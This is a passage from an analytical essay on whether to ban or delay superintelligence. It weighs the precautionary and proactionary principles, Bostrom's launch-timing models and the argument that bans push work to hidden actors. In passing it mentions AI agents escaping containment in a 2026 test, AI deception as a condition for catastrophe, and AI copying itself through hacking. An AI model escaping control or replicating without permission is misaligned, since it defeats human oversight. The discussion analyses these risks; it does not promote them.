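3. They assume that restrictions do no harm. But restrictions that hold back the economy lower living standards, and poorer people are less healthy.
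4. They ignore the benefits of technology and are too trusting of nature. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that almost all of people's exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones.
5. They shift the burden of proof illegitimately, by portraying innovators as reckless and themselves as responsible.
6. They abandon the approach of common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk.

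Some of these charges target an extreme version of the principle. One wording that More attacks would permit no new technology without scientific proof that it would do no harm. The European Commission had already warned officials against seeking zero risk. He later conceded that the principle does not explicitly favour nature over humanity, and said the bias comes from how people use it.

The first, third and fourth charges are a real problem for anyone who wants to forgo advanced AI, because maximin is reasonable only if the worst outcome of forgoing it is acceptable. The fifth is weaker, since More also assigns the burden of proof in advance, but to the other side. The sixth does not apply to existential risks. Liability works because injured people can sue and companies take care when they expect to pay. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts, and even after a disaster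 that killed a few million people, no developer could pay the damages.

### More's rules applied to advanced AI

More wrote his principle with chemicals and biotechnology in mind, but four of its rules bear directly on AI. The rule of triage puts known and proven threats to health ahead of hypothetical ones. It favours treatments that already work and research that is already producing results, and a moratorium on superintelligence could allow both to continue. The rule doesn't clearly favour building advanced AI, because although cancer and malaria are proven threats and an AI catastrophe is hypothetical, the cures that advanced AI might discover are hypothetical too.

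Symmetrical treatment means judging technological and natural risks by the same standard. This supports More's insistence on counting deaths from ageing, which people tend to overlook because they are natural. But it also makes the risk from AI look large beside natural threats to the species. Verdoux quotes an estimate that an asteroid one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, which gives a chance of about 0.015% between now and 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI over roughly the same period was 0.38%, about 25 times as high, and an asteroid of that size would probably not kill everyone.

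Under the rule of proportionality, decision-makers should consider restrictions only when a harm has both significant probability and significant severity. They may also discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so no discount applies. Whether 5% is a significant probability is a matter of judgement, but a 5% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur from all causes in six or seven years. A proportionate restriction could therefore be severe.

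A defender of precaution can also cite More's own rule about priorities. Under that rule, decision-makers choosing among measures against unwanted side effects should put irreversible harms ahead of transient ones, and no harm is more irreversible than extinction. More could reply that the same rule puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. He could add that every individual death is irreversible too. These considerations conflict in the case of advanced AI, and the rule doesn't settle which should take priority.

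Max More describes the proactionary principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. This is hard to reconcile with where he places the burden of proof, but it fits the rest of his rules fairly well. Someone who accepted all of them and believed the risk of extinction was 5% could support strict limits on AI.

### Risk as an opportunity

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, defends a more ambitious version of the idea. In an article that shares its title, *The Proactionary Principle*, with More's text, he contrasts governments that see their main job as protecting people with governments that want to promote them. Protective governments can come to treat reducing risk as an end in itself. Proactionaries believe that calculated risk-taking is essential to progress, and that the capacity for progress defines the human species. They think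 forbidding radical experiments puts people in greater danger by denying them the knowledge they need to overcome their natural limits.

Fuller also distrusts long-range forecasts of disaster, because scientists will probably replace any current model before the date of the catastrophe it predicts. This is a fair warning, but the new model could just as well show that the danger is greater or closer.

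Fuller's practical example is seasteading, in which researchers would live on ships just outside territorial waters and vetted volunteers could take part in experiments that ethics boards on land would refuse. He thinks the results, good or bad, should be public. The arrangement is defensible because the volunteers have agreed to the risk and the ship keeps it away from everyone else, but neither would be true of an experiment with superintelligence.

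In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller complains that talk of existential risk has revived the precautionary principle as a "generalized world-view". A principle that officials once applied to particular chemicals has become a general attitude to the future. Like More, he mentions Pascal's wager, but he makes a different objection, that the size of the imagined loss distracts people from how unlikely it is.

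Fuller would rather prepare to recover from a catastrophe. His model is Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation who asked how survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Technologies developed for that purpose might be useful even if the war never came, and Fuller credits such thinking with some of Silicon Valley's wealth. He suggests that survivors could even have an advantage, like countries that industrialized late and learned from those that had gone first.

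All of this assumes that some people would survive. Fuller writes that humans are too weak to make something that could annihilate all of humanity, but strong enough to recover from their mistakes. If he is right, there is little reason to treat existential risk as a special category. But he gives no argument for this claim in the essay, and Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book arguing that superintelligence would be the exception.

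### Whether the two principles are really opposed

Holbrook and Briggle (2013) argue in *Knowing and acting* that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less than their opposite burdens of proof suggest. Max More had written that people should let a thousand flowers bloom and then inspect them for infestation. Holbrook and Briggle add that a precautionary gardener would inspect the seeds before sowing them. But More does not recommend acting in complete ignorance, and the European Commission did not demand complete knowledge. The two principles differ in degree, over how much people need to know before they act.

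Holbrook and Briggle also offer a cynical reading, in which people use both principles to disguise values they already hold. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, is precautionary about fracking for gas but proactionary about wind and solar power. An investor in gas could describe the loss of his returns as the worst outcome and call drilling the precaution. Likewise, someone who mainly fears dying before doctors can cure ageing may regard building advanced AI as the cautious course. On their more hopeful reading, the principles help people discuss such differences of value openly. Either way, Holbrook and Briggle warn against treating a principle as a procedure that can make decisions by itself.

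Many disputes about technology are over how much to learn before acting. With advanced AI, though, differences in how much we learn first can have drastic consequences. Max More's approach depends on learning from mistakes, so it fails if the first serious mistake leaves no chance to try again.

### What a year of delay costs

The transhumanist case rests mostly on the deaths that occur while humanity waits, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter. Suppose that a successful advanced AI would end most deaths and a failed one would kill everyone. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch the AI now, *p*′ the risk if they wait a year, and *m* the share of people who die in an ordinary year.

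If developers launch now, the expected share of today's people who survive is 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, it is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*′). Waiting is better for people now alive when the second number is larger, which means that the reduction in risk must satisfy

*p* − *p*′ > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so the annual death rate *m* is about 0.75%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points.

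| Risk if launched now | Reduction needed from a year's wait | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

People who think the risk is high should therefore want to wait even if safety research is going slowly. If the risk is below 0.75%, a one-year delay does more harm than good, even if it removes the danger completely. Nobody can estimate the risk to within half a percentage point, since a change of wording doubled the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues. So the calculation shows what the disagreement is about, but a government can't use it to decide whether to wait.

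The argument also depends on strong assumptions: that only the survival of people now alive counts, that waiting brings no other dangers, that everyone who could launch the AI waits, and, most importantly, that advanced AI would end most deaths. If it would prevent only half of those deaths, the required reduction in risk is half as large, or about 0.3 percentage points at a 20% risk. Narrow medical systems, which many proposals for a halt would allow, also weaken the case for haste, because they could save some of those lives without advanced AI.

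### Bostrom on the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, works out this calculation much more fully in his 2026 paper. He thinks building superintelligence is like a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

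His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points for average life expectancy, and they ignore how people feel about all-or-nothing gambles. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

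He then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, and calculates how long people should wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

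The longest waits occur when risks are high and progress is fairly slow. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is fast, people soon get most of what they were waiting for.

One of Bostrom's assumptions makes delay look more expensive than it is. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, and to match an average of 40 remaining years that chance has to be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. This is more than three times the actual death rate, because most people alive today are not yet old. In his model the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

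(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his figures give a limit of about 19%. With the actual death rate of 0.75% it is about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's people would be getting older in the meantime and dying at a rising rate. Even so, the case for a launch within months depends heavily on this simplification.

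With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but it changes to never launching if people discount future years of life at 3% a year. Bostrom points out that the best time to launch also differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

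In Bostrom's more elaborate models, developers learn most about safety once they have a working system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would have to keep a potentially catastrophic system under control throughout the pause, but OpenAI could not contain its own agents in a test in July 2026. They would also have to hold back while competitors caught up, and Bostrom says that any current lead is only a few months. He lists many ways a pause could backfire and does not recommend any particular policy.

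### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom had argued for nearly the opposite priority, safety over speed, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper considers all the people who could live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of those potential lives, because the resources would last for billions of years, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

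In the formula for a year's delay, this replaces 0.75% with about one billionth, so almost any reduction in risk justifies another year of waiting. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the later one deliberately considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for other work. But a reader who cares about both groups has to decide how much weight to give each. Even a small weight on future generations has a large effect on the result, because there could be so many of them.

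Other models give intermediate results. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. In this model, accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and people who care only about their own survival should accept even more. So it matters who makes the decision, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

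The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of recklessness for publishing the calculation about existing people first. Many people alive today care what happens after they die, and the model omits that concern. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A reply to similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethical view, not as the correct view all things considered.

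The objection about consent is strong because the surgery comparison depends on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. A transhumanist could answer that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay. But failing to rescue people by a method that might not work is different from exposing them to a new danger without asking.

### Transhumanists who want more caution

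Verdoux shares More's goal but rejects his optimism. Before 1945, he argues, humanity faced one or two kinds of existential risk, chiefly the impact of a large asteroid or comet. By Bostrom's count there are now, or soon will be, 23, and nearly all of them come from technology. He also thinks transhumanists tell the history of technology selectively. More lists the chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays that people would have lacked if they had always followed the precautionary principle. Verdoux points to the problems inventions create, including lead in petrol and the pesticide DDT. People may celebrate a defence against a dangerous new machine as progress when it has only made them about as safe as they were before the machine existed.

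Verdoux argues that transforming both people and their world is the safest route available, even though it makes self-destruction more likely. He compares it with relinquishment, a return to a life without advanced technology, and what the philosopher Mark Walker (2009) called "steady as she goes", meaning carrying on much as now. He counts Walker among the transhumanists whose work already points towards supporting enhancement without believing in progress. Verdoux's argument defends transhumanism without relying on promised benefits. But it doesn't justify rushing towards superintelligence, because a person can support enhancing humans and still want to delay building machines that would surpass them.

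The futurist David Wood disagrees with More about AI itself. After More published a 2023 essay on what he called existential opportunity, Wood (2023) accused him in *The rise of AI* of offering only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. Wood wanted a third, responsible development, which he compared to travellers looking for a safe place to bridge a dangerous river so they can reach the fertile valley beyond.

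More and Wood also disagreed about how to estimate the danger. More's essay listed eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If a catastrophe requires all eight, their probabilities have to be multiplied, and eight conditions at 50% each give only 0.4%. Wood objected that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, such as design flaws, hacking and unexpected interactions between systems, so people should add probabilities instead. Four independent routes at 3% each give a total of nearly 12%. Both methods can apply, since there may be several routes and each may require several conditions. Wood himself thinks a catastrophe would take a combination of things going wrong, so some multiplication is still needed.

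More replied that he had also been uneasy about multiplying, and had instead used a list of obstacles to disaster. He accepted that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks, but thought his own list still suited the specific scenario of AI doom. He also denied wanting AI as fast as possible without safety measures.

Their remaining disagreement is about regulation. Wood distinguishes harm, which is local and teaches people something, from ruin, which is global. He would let developers make mistakes that risk only harm, and hold them to a stricter standard where ruin is possible. But More doubts that a central AI agency would behave so sensibly, because regulators have their own incentives and industries often capture them. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of harmful regulation. He prefers to rely on liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance.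 These mostly deal with damage after it has happened, so they suit harm much better than ruin.

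## The argument that a ban moves the decision to a few hidden actors

The arithmetic of waiting assumed that everyone who could launch advanced AI would wait. People who make the deferral argument instead expect a ban to stop the developers who obey the law and leave the work to those who don't. Most steps of their argument appeared in a 1986 book about nanotechnology, long before today's AI companies existed.

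### Drexler on why suppression would fail

In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler considered how people might stop the development of molecular machines and AI. He expected both to give enormous power to whoever had them first, whom he called the leading force.

Individual researchers could refuse to do dangerous work, but others would do it. Citizens could press for laws against it, but only where they have power, so the most they could do is let a more repressive state take the lead. Drexler called this unilateral disarmament and thought it more dangerous than giving up nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons cannot occupy territory or rule people, so a country without them can still resist an invader. But he thought an aggressor with advanced AI or nanotechnology could conquer even a nation of dedicated fighters.

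A worldwide, verifiable ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he saw two obstacles. The first was that ordinary computing leads to AI in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop, whereas nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, which set them apart from other activities. The second was that software is intangible, which makes it harder for inspectors to find than a reactor. He asked how anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement wasn't close to a breakthrough.

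The last resort was force, which would require one power to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, refrain from building the technology itself and watch the whole world forever. If its attention lapsed, threats would emerge in secret, and nobody would have worked openly on defences against them.

The hacker in the basement, like Joy's lone inventor, is now unlikely to build advanced AI. The point about small steps has held up better, because anyone drafting a ban still has to draw a line somewhere in a continuous series of useful systems.

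Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a large enough lead to be cautious, rather than have everyone go as fast as possible. He thought activists could help by delaying selected threats. He also accepted that his plan would bring "a concentration of power greater than any in history", which he hoped democratic institutions could keep in check. A few actors would therefore develop the technology first with or without a ban, and Drexler opposed one because he preferred actors who answered to voters.

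### The replies to Joy

Joy's essay revived the question in 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted much of what Joy had written about the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology comes from a trend towards miniaturization throughout industry, so there is no central project for a government to close. In his view, abandoning it would push the work "underground", where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on the expertise.

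Kurzweil still wanted fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. But terrorists who defied a broad ban would defy a narrow one too, so the advantage of a narrow ban must be that it leaves everyone else free to develop defences. Kurzweil's example was computer viruses, which do little damage compared with the benefits of computers because defenders have kept up with them. Those defenders learned from many small attacks, and it is hard to see how defenders could get the same practice against a first superintelligence.

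Max More went further in his essay for the Extropy Institute. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero", because governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. That failure was partial, since only nine states have them today. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up development.

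Three years later these objections had become the transhumanist movement's standard answer. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a ban might increase the danger by delaying protective uses of the technology and by weakening those who complied relative to "less scrupulous groups who defy it". The delay would matter even if nobody broke the ban, for example if a natural pandemic broke out and vaccines against it depended on the banned technology.

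Unlike More's essay, the FAQ also concedes that whether anyone can verify and enforce a ban may change as surveillance technology and international relations change. On this view a ban may be futile now and workable in twenty years, or the reverse, and each generation has to look at the evidence again.

In *The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies* (2009), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel saw a strong, though not unassailable, argument for developing beneficial technology quickly, before others developed something worse. His reason was that many groups were working without coordination, often for military purposes. He wrote that humanity should almost certainly proceed very differently if the world were peaceful and a benevolent committee chose the pace of every technology.

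Goertzel's argument is about a race and applies even if no one hides. It depends on a lack of coordination, which supporters of a treaty want to change, so they could accept everything he wrote and still ask governments to negotiate.

### The argument since 2025

The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence brought the argument back. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an article in the online magazine Mindplex, argues that if the West banned superintelligence, China would speed up, North Korea or Iran might build it covertly, and criminals might use leaked code or underground laboratories, so that "only outlaws will develop it". The writer also says he cannot support any ban because he believes humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent successors, so he would oppose one even without this argument.

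Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful systems is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build them nearly as fast. If all companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way of convincing them to stop.

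American politicians make similar arguments. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Four predictions

These writers do not all expect the same result from a ban. The work might go to secret groups or to rival states, which would not need to hide. It might go to a few licensed or government projects that the ban exempts, or it might stop until the ban collapses and then resume.

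People who don't separate these predictions can always avoid an objection to one by switching to another. They can respond to doubts that terrorists could train a leading system by pointing to China, and to a proposed treaty with China by pointing to terrorists. It is better to ask what would have to be true for each prediction to hold.

| Where the work goes | Is it attainable? | Does the ban leak? | Are the outsiders less careful? | Does whoever is first decide for everyone? |
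|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clandestine groups | Must be within reach of a group that has to hide | Must leak despite inspections | Needed | Needed |
| Rival states | Must be within reach of a state | A state must refuse to join, or cheat | Needed | Needed |
| Licensed or state projects | Must be within reach of the project | Not needed, because the exemption is legal | Not needed if the complaint is about accountability | Needed |
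| Nowhere, until later | Must be within reach eventually | Must fail sooner or later | Not needed | Not needed |

The prediction about clandestine groups depends on the most conditions, because a group in hiding must still gather everything the work requires. The prediction about licensed projects could come true without anyone breaking the law. A ban on private development that exempted one government laboratory would deliberately create such a project, and its staff might be more careful than today's companies because they would have no competitor to beat. The complaint would be that nobody else had a say in the decision. Whether open competition would spread power more widely is a separate question.

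The objection that a ban would only postpone advanced AI needs the fewest premises, but it is also the weakest. If a ban changes nothing except the date, people lose some years of benefits and gain the same number of years without the danger.

### Whether someone will build it eventually

All four predictions assume that advanced AI is attainable. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) generalizes this assumption as the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Funding and policy affect which capabilities come first. But as instruments and understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

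A ban on advanced AI would have to become stricter over time, because engineers would go on improving chips and software for permitted purposes. A project that once needed a large company might later need only a small one.

Bostrom does not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some important capability were possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. It would also be false if people could develop a technology but never did, even though research in general continued, as could happen under a successful permanent ban. Using the conjecture to show that every ban will fail is therefore circular, because accepting the conjecture already means assuming that such bans will fail.

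The conjecture also gives no date, so it is consistent with advanced AI arriving in ten years or in a thousand. As Bostrom points out, people can also obtain a capability without using it. This is reassuring about a missile, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, but less so about a superintelligence, which might act on its own as soon as someone ran it.

### Whether rivals would carry on

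Amodei says that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", but his plan depends on slowing them down. Democracies would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a few years to build powerful AI more carefully. If export controls can hold back a large state for years, similar controls could probably hold back a criminal group for longer.

He could answer that export controls don't need the other side's consent, whereas a worldwide halt does. This is a fair answer about states, but it does little to support the claim about clandestine groups, which have no chip industry and would have to buy, rent or steal what they needed.

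Journalists often describe the rivalry between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in the title *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. But some developers describe a different game, in which they would stop if the others did. The British peer Lord Hunt writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

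Hassabis describes something closer to an assurance game, in which each player would rather stop than continue if the others stop too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, he would do best by carrying on while the others paused. The players he describes already have a motive to stop but lack evidence that the others have stopped.

Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown needed several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. This is an objection to one laboratory stopping alone, whereas a worldwide ban with inspections would try to create the conditions Anthropic listed. However, saying that it would stop if others did commits a laboratory to little until others offer to stop.

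The evidence about governments is mixed. Qi quotes Chinese experts who regard even American calls to slow down as attempts to contain China, which suggests that a proposal from Washington would meet distrust. But two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A few days before, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

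In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) warns against reading too much into this. The Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail, the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China has not agreed to a halt, but it is hard to be as sure as Amodei was that no agreement could ever make it halt.

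Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), wants the United States and its allies to combine a ban at home with agreements abroad and a policy of deterring anyone else from building superintelligence. This answers the objection that a ban would be unilateral disarmament, since other countries would be held to it too. But it also raises Drexler's worry about enforcement by force again, because threatening a nuclear-armed state is dangerous whether or not the threat works.

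### Whether the outsiders would be less careful

More and Kurzweil assumed that the people who defied a ban would be the worst people to have the technology. This is true of terrorists by definition, but it has to be argued for a rival state. Amodei's argument is that China is autocratic and uses advanced technology for surveillance. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to him, objects that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive.

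This distinction is useful when the fear is conquest, but less so when the fear is an accident. A peaceful government could lose control of a superintelligence, and an aggressive one might test its systems thoroughly because it wanted them to obey.

Secrecy itself is a better reason to expect carelessness. A hidden project could not publish its methods for criticism, invite outside evaluators or recruit openly from the few people who understand the safety problems. Its members might also hurry because they feared discovery. But developers who work in the open also hurry, because they fear each other, and OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July 2026 despite being an open company with expert staff. Hidden projects may well be more dangerous, but nobody has measured by how much.

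The argument assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first decides for everyone. Whether that is true depends on how quickly a lead turns into power. Drexler thought that with advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If so, the first group to succeed would decide for everyone. If power grew over months or years, governments that discovered an illegal project could still stop it or catch up, and the first group to break the ban would not have decided for everyone else.

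### How likely a breach must be

How likely a ban is to fail matters as much as whether it can fail. Let *q* be the chance that someone outside the ban builds advanced AI, and *p_c* the risk of catastrophe if they do. Let *p_o* be the risk of catastrophe under open development, assuming for simplicity that open development is certain to produce advanced AI. Both risks should cover permanent tyranny as well as extinction, because Bostrom's 2003 FAQ counts a superintelligence that serves only a small group as an existential risk.

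Without a ban the risk is *p_o*. With one it is *q* × *p_c*, because the outsiders have to succeed before they can cause a catastrophe. A ban therefore lowers the risk when

*q* < *p_o* / *p_c*

If the risk is 10% under open development and 40% if the outsiders build it, a ban lowers the risk as long as *q* is below 25%. The next table gives this limit for other values.

| Risk under open development | Outsiders' risk 20% | Outsiders' risk 40% | Outsiders' risk 80% |
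|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | No limit | No limit | 62.5% |

A ban that one project in ten evaded could still remove most of the danger, so showing that some projects would evade a ban isn't enough to make the case against it.

The outsiders' risk cannot exceed 100%, so a ban lowers the risk when *q* is smaller than *p_o*, however reckless the outsiders are. Yudkowsky and Soares put both risks close to 100%, so in their view almost any ban that might hold is worth having. The deferral argument is most persuasive to people who think that open development is fairly safe and that outsiders would be very dangerous.

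If open development has only an 80% chance of succeeding, the limit falls from 25% to 20%, because the ban then removes less risk. Also, *q* and *p_c* may not be independent. Stricter enforcement would stop less committed developers and leave only the most determined outsiders, who might also be the most reckless. If it reduced *q* from 30% to 15% but raised *p_c* from 40% to 60%, the overall risk under the ban would still fall from 12% to 9%, below the 10% risk of open development.

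For AI, *q* would depend on facts about chips, data centres and inspections. The inequality also leaves out the benefits people would lose under a ban and any other dangers that advanced AI might have prevented, so it can show that a ban lowers the risk from AI but not that the ban is justified overall.

### What "only defers" would require

Someone who says that a ban only postpones advanced AI is claiming that *q* is close to 1. If *q* is exactly 1, the ban in the example raises the risk from 10% to 40%.

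But this assumes that the risks stay the same while the ban lasts. If safety research reduced the outsiders' risk by a tenth each year, that risk would fall from 40% to 10% in about 13 years, and a ban that lasted longer than that would lower the risk even though someone was certain to break it. Outsiders would have to learn about the research and choose to use it, which they might do because they wouldn't gain from a system that killed them.

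Delay could also make matters worse. Bostrom expects developers to learn most about safety from working systems, which a ban would forbid. Chips might also become cheaper, allowing more groups to build advanced AI, including more reckless ones. Defenders of a ban therefore have to explain how people would use the extra time, though opponents can't dismiss it as worthless.

A moratorium has another possible ending, in which developers meet the conditions and open work resumes at a lower risk *p_o*′. If *q* is now the chance that an outsider succeeds before then, the total risk is *q* × *p_c* + (1 − *q*) × *p_o*′. The moratorium lowers the risk when

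*q* < (*p_o* − *p_o*′) / (*p_c* − *p_o*′)

With the same figures, and an open risk that falls from 10% to 5% during the moratorium, the limit on *q* is about 14%. This is stricter than the 25% for a permanent ban, because the later open development still carries some risk. But *q* should also be smaller, because the outsiders have only until the moratorium ends to succeed. A moratorium also lets humanity eventually get the benefits.

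### Others will do it anyway

Even if someone were certain to build advanced AI, that alone would not make it morally permissible for a particular company or government to build it first.

1. If we do not build advanced AI, others will.
2. So our refusal would not prevent whatever harm it does.
3. If refusing to do something would not prevent the harm, it is permissible to do it.

Therefore we may build it.

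The third premise is false. Suppose someone finds a wallet on a bench and is sure that the next passer-by would take the money. The owner will lose it either way, but the finder who pockets it is still a thief. A competitor's readiness to build advanced AI also doesn't mean that the people endangered by it have consented.

Even if we judge acts only by their results, doing what others would do anyway could be wrong, because the results are seldom identical. Amodei says that other companies would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", and in a race over safety a delay of some months could matter.

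Builders have a better reply, based on harm reduction. Health workers who give clean needles to people who inject drugs argue that fewer people will catch HIV. Their argument doesn't require drug use to be harmless, or its inevitability to excuse everything. Similarly, a careful company might say that it builds advanced AI because holding back would leave the lead to a careless one.

This reply works only if the careful company replaces a careless one instead of becoming an additional competitor. Suppose the careless company would develop AI at a 12% risk, and the careful one could do it at 8%. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of being first, the average risk falls to 10%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and adds two percentage points to each one's risk, the average returns to 12%, and the careful company's entry has not reduced the risk. A health worker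 who hands out needles does not face this problem, because the needles do not make other people inject more.

The company also judges its own carefulness. Every developer can believe it is more responsible than the rest, and if all of them act on that belief, they create the race that each gives as its reason for taking part. The claim that others will build advanced AI anyway is then true partly because they all believe it.

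Some people in the industry have begun to question that belief. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers "may have to pace" AI, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, Axios reported. In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to slow down, eight months after describing a substantial slowdown as untenable. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

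A company that justifies building advanced AI as harm reduction is relying on the claim that its rivals will not stop. It does not have to stop alone to be consistent, but it would lose its justification if governments offered a halt that bound those rivals and that inspectors could verify. Until then, it has a reason to help bring about such an offer.

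## The case for limited restraint instead of a ban

Few people who reject a ban want development to go on without limits. Kurzweil, Wood and Amodei all accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but they look for a narrower restriction than giving up the technology altogether. That restriction has to be mild enough for developers and governments to accept and still strict enough to reduce the danger.

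### Kurzweil's narrow rule

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that people should give up some technology, and thought their real disagreement was about how much. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology, Joy wanted to give up whole fields, and Kurzweil wanted to give up particular designs. Kurzweil's main example was the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that copy themselves in a natural environment. Drexler had founded the institute.

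He also suggested banning machines that carry their own instructions for replication. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture" would instead require each machine to get those instructions from a secure central server. Whoever ran the server could stop the copying.

These rules are attractive because they separate the danger from the benefits. A molecular machine that makes medicines does not need to carry instructions for copying itself. Kurzweil admitted that the same design is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic code. He also thought narrow rules would not be enough by themselves and wanted regulatory oversight, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his version of restraint is more intrusive than it first sounds.

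### What the equivalent for AI would be

The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. Many companies already use something like the Broadcast Architecture. They keep their trained systems on their own servers, and customers can only send requests to them. Developers who release a system for download give up that control.

But in how it might come to replicate, AI is more like biology than like Kurzweil's molecular machines, which replicate only if someone designs them to. An AI system that is good enough at programming and hacking might be able to copy itself without anyone having planned it, and this ability would not be a separate part that its developers could leave out.

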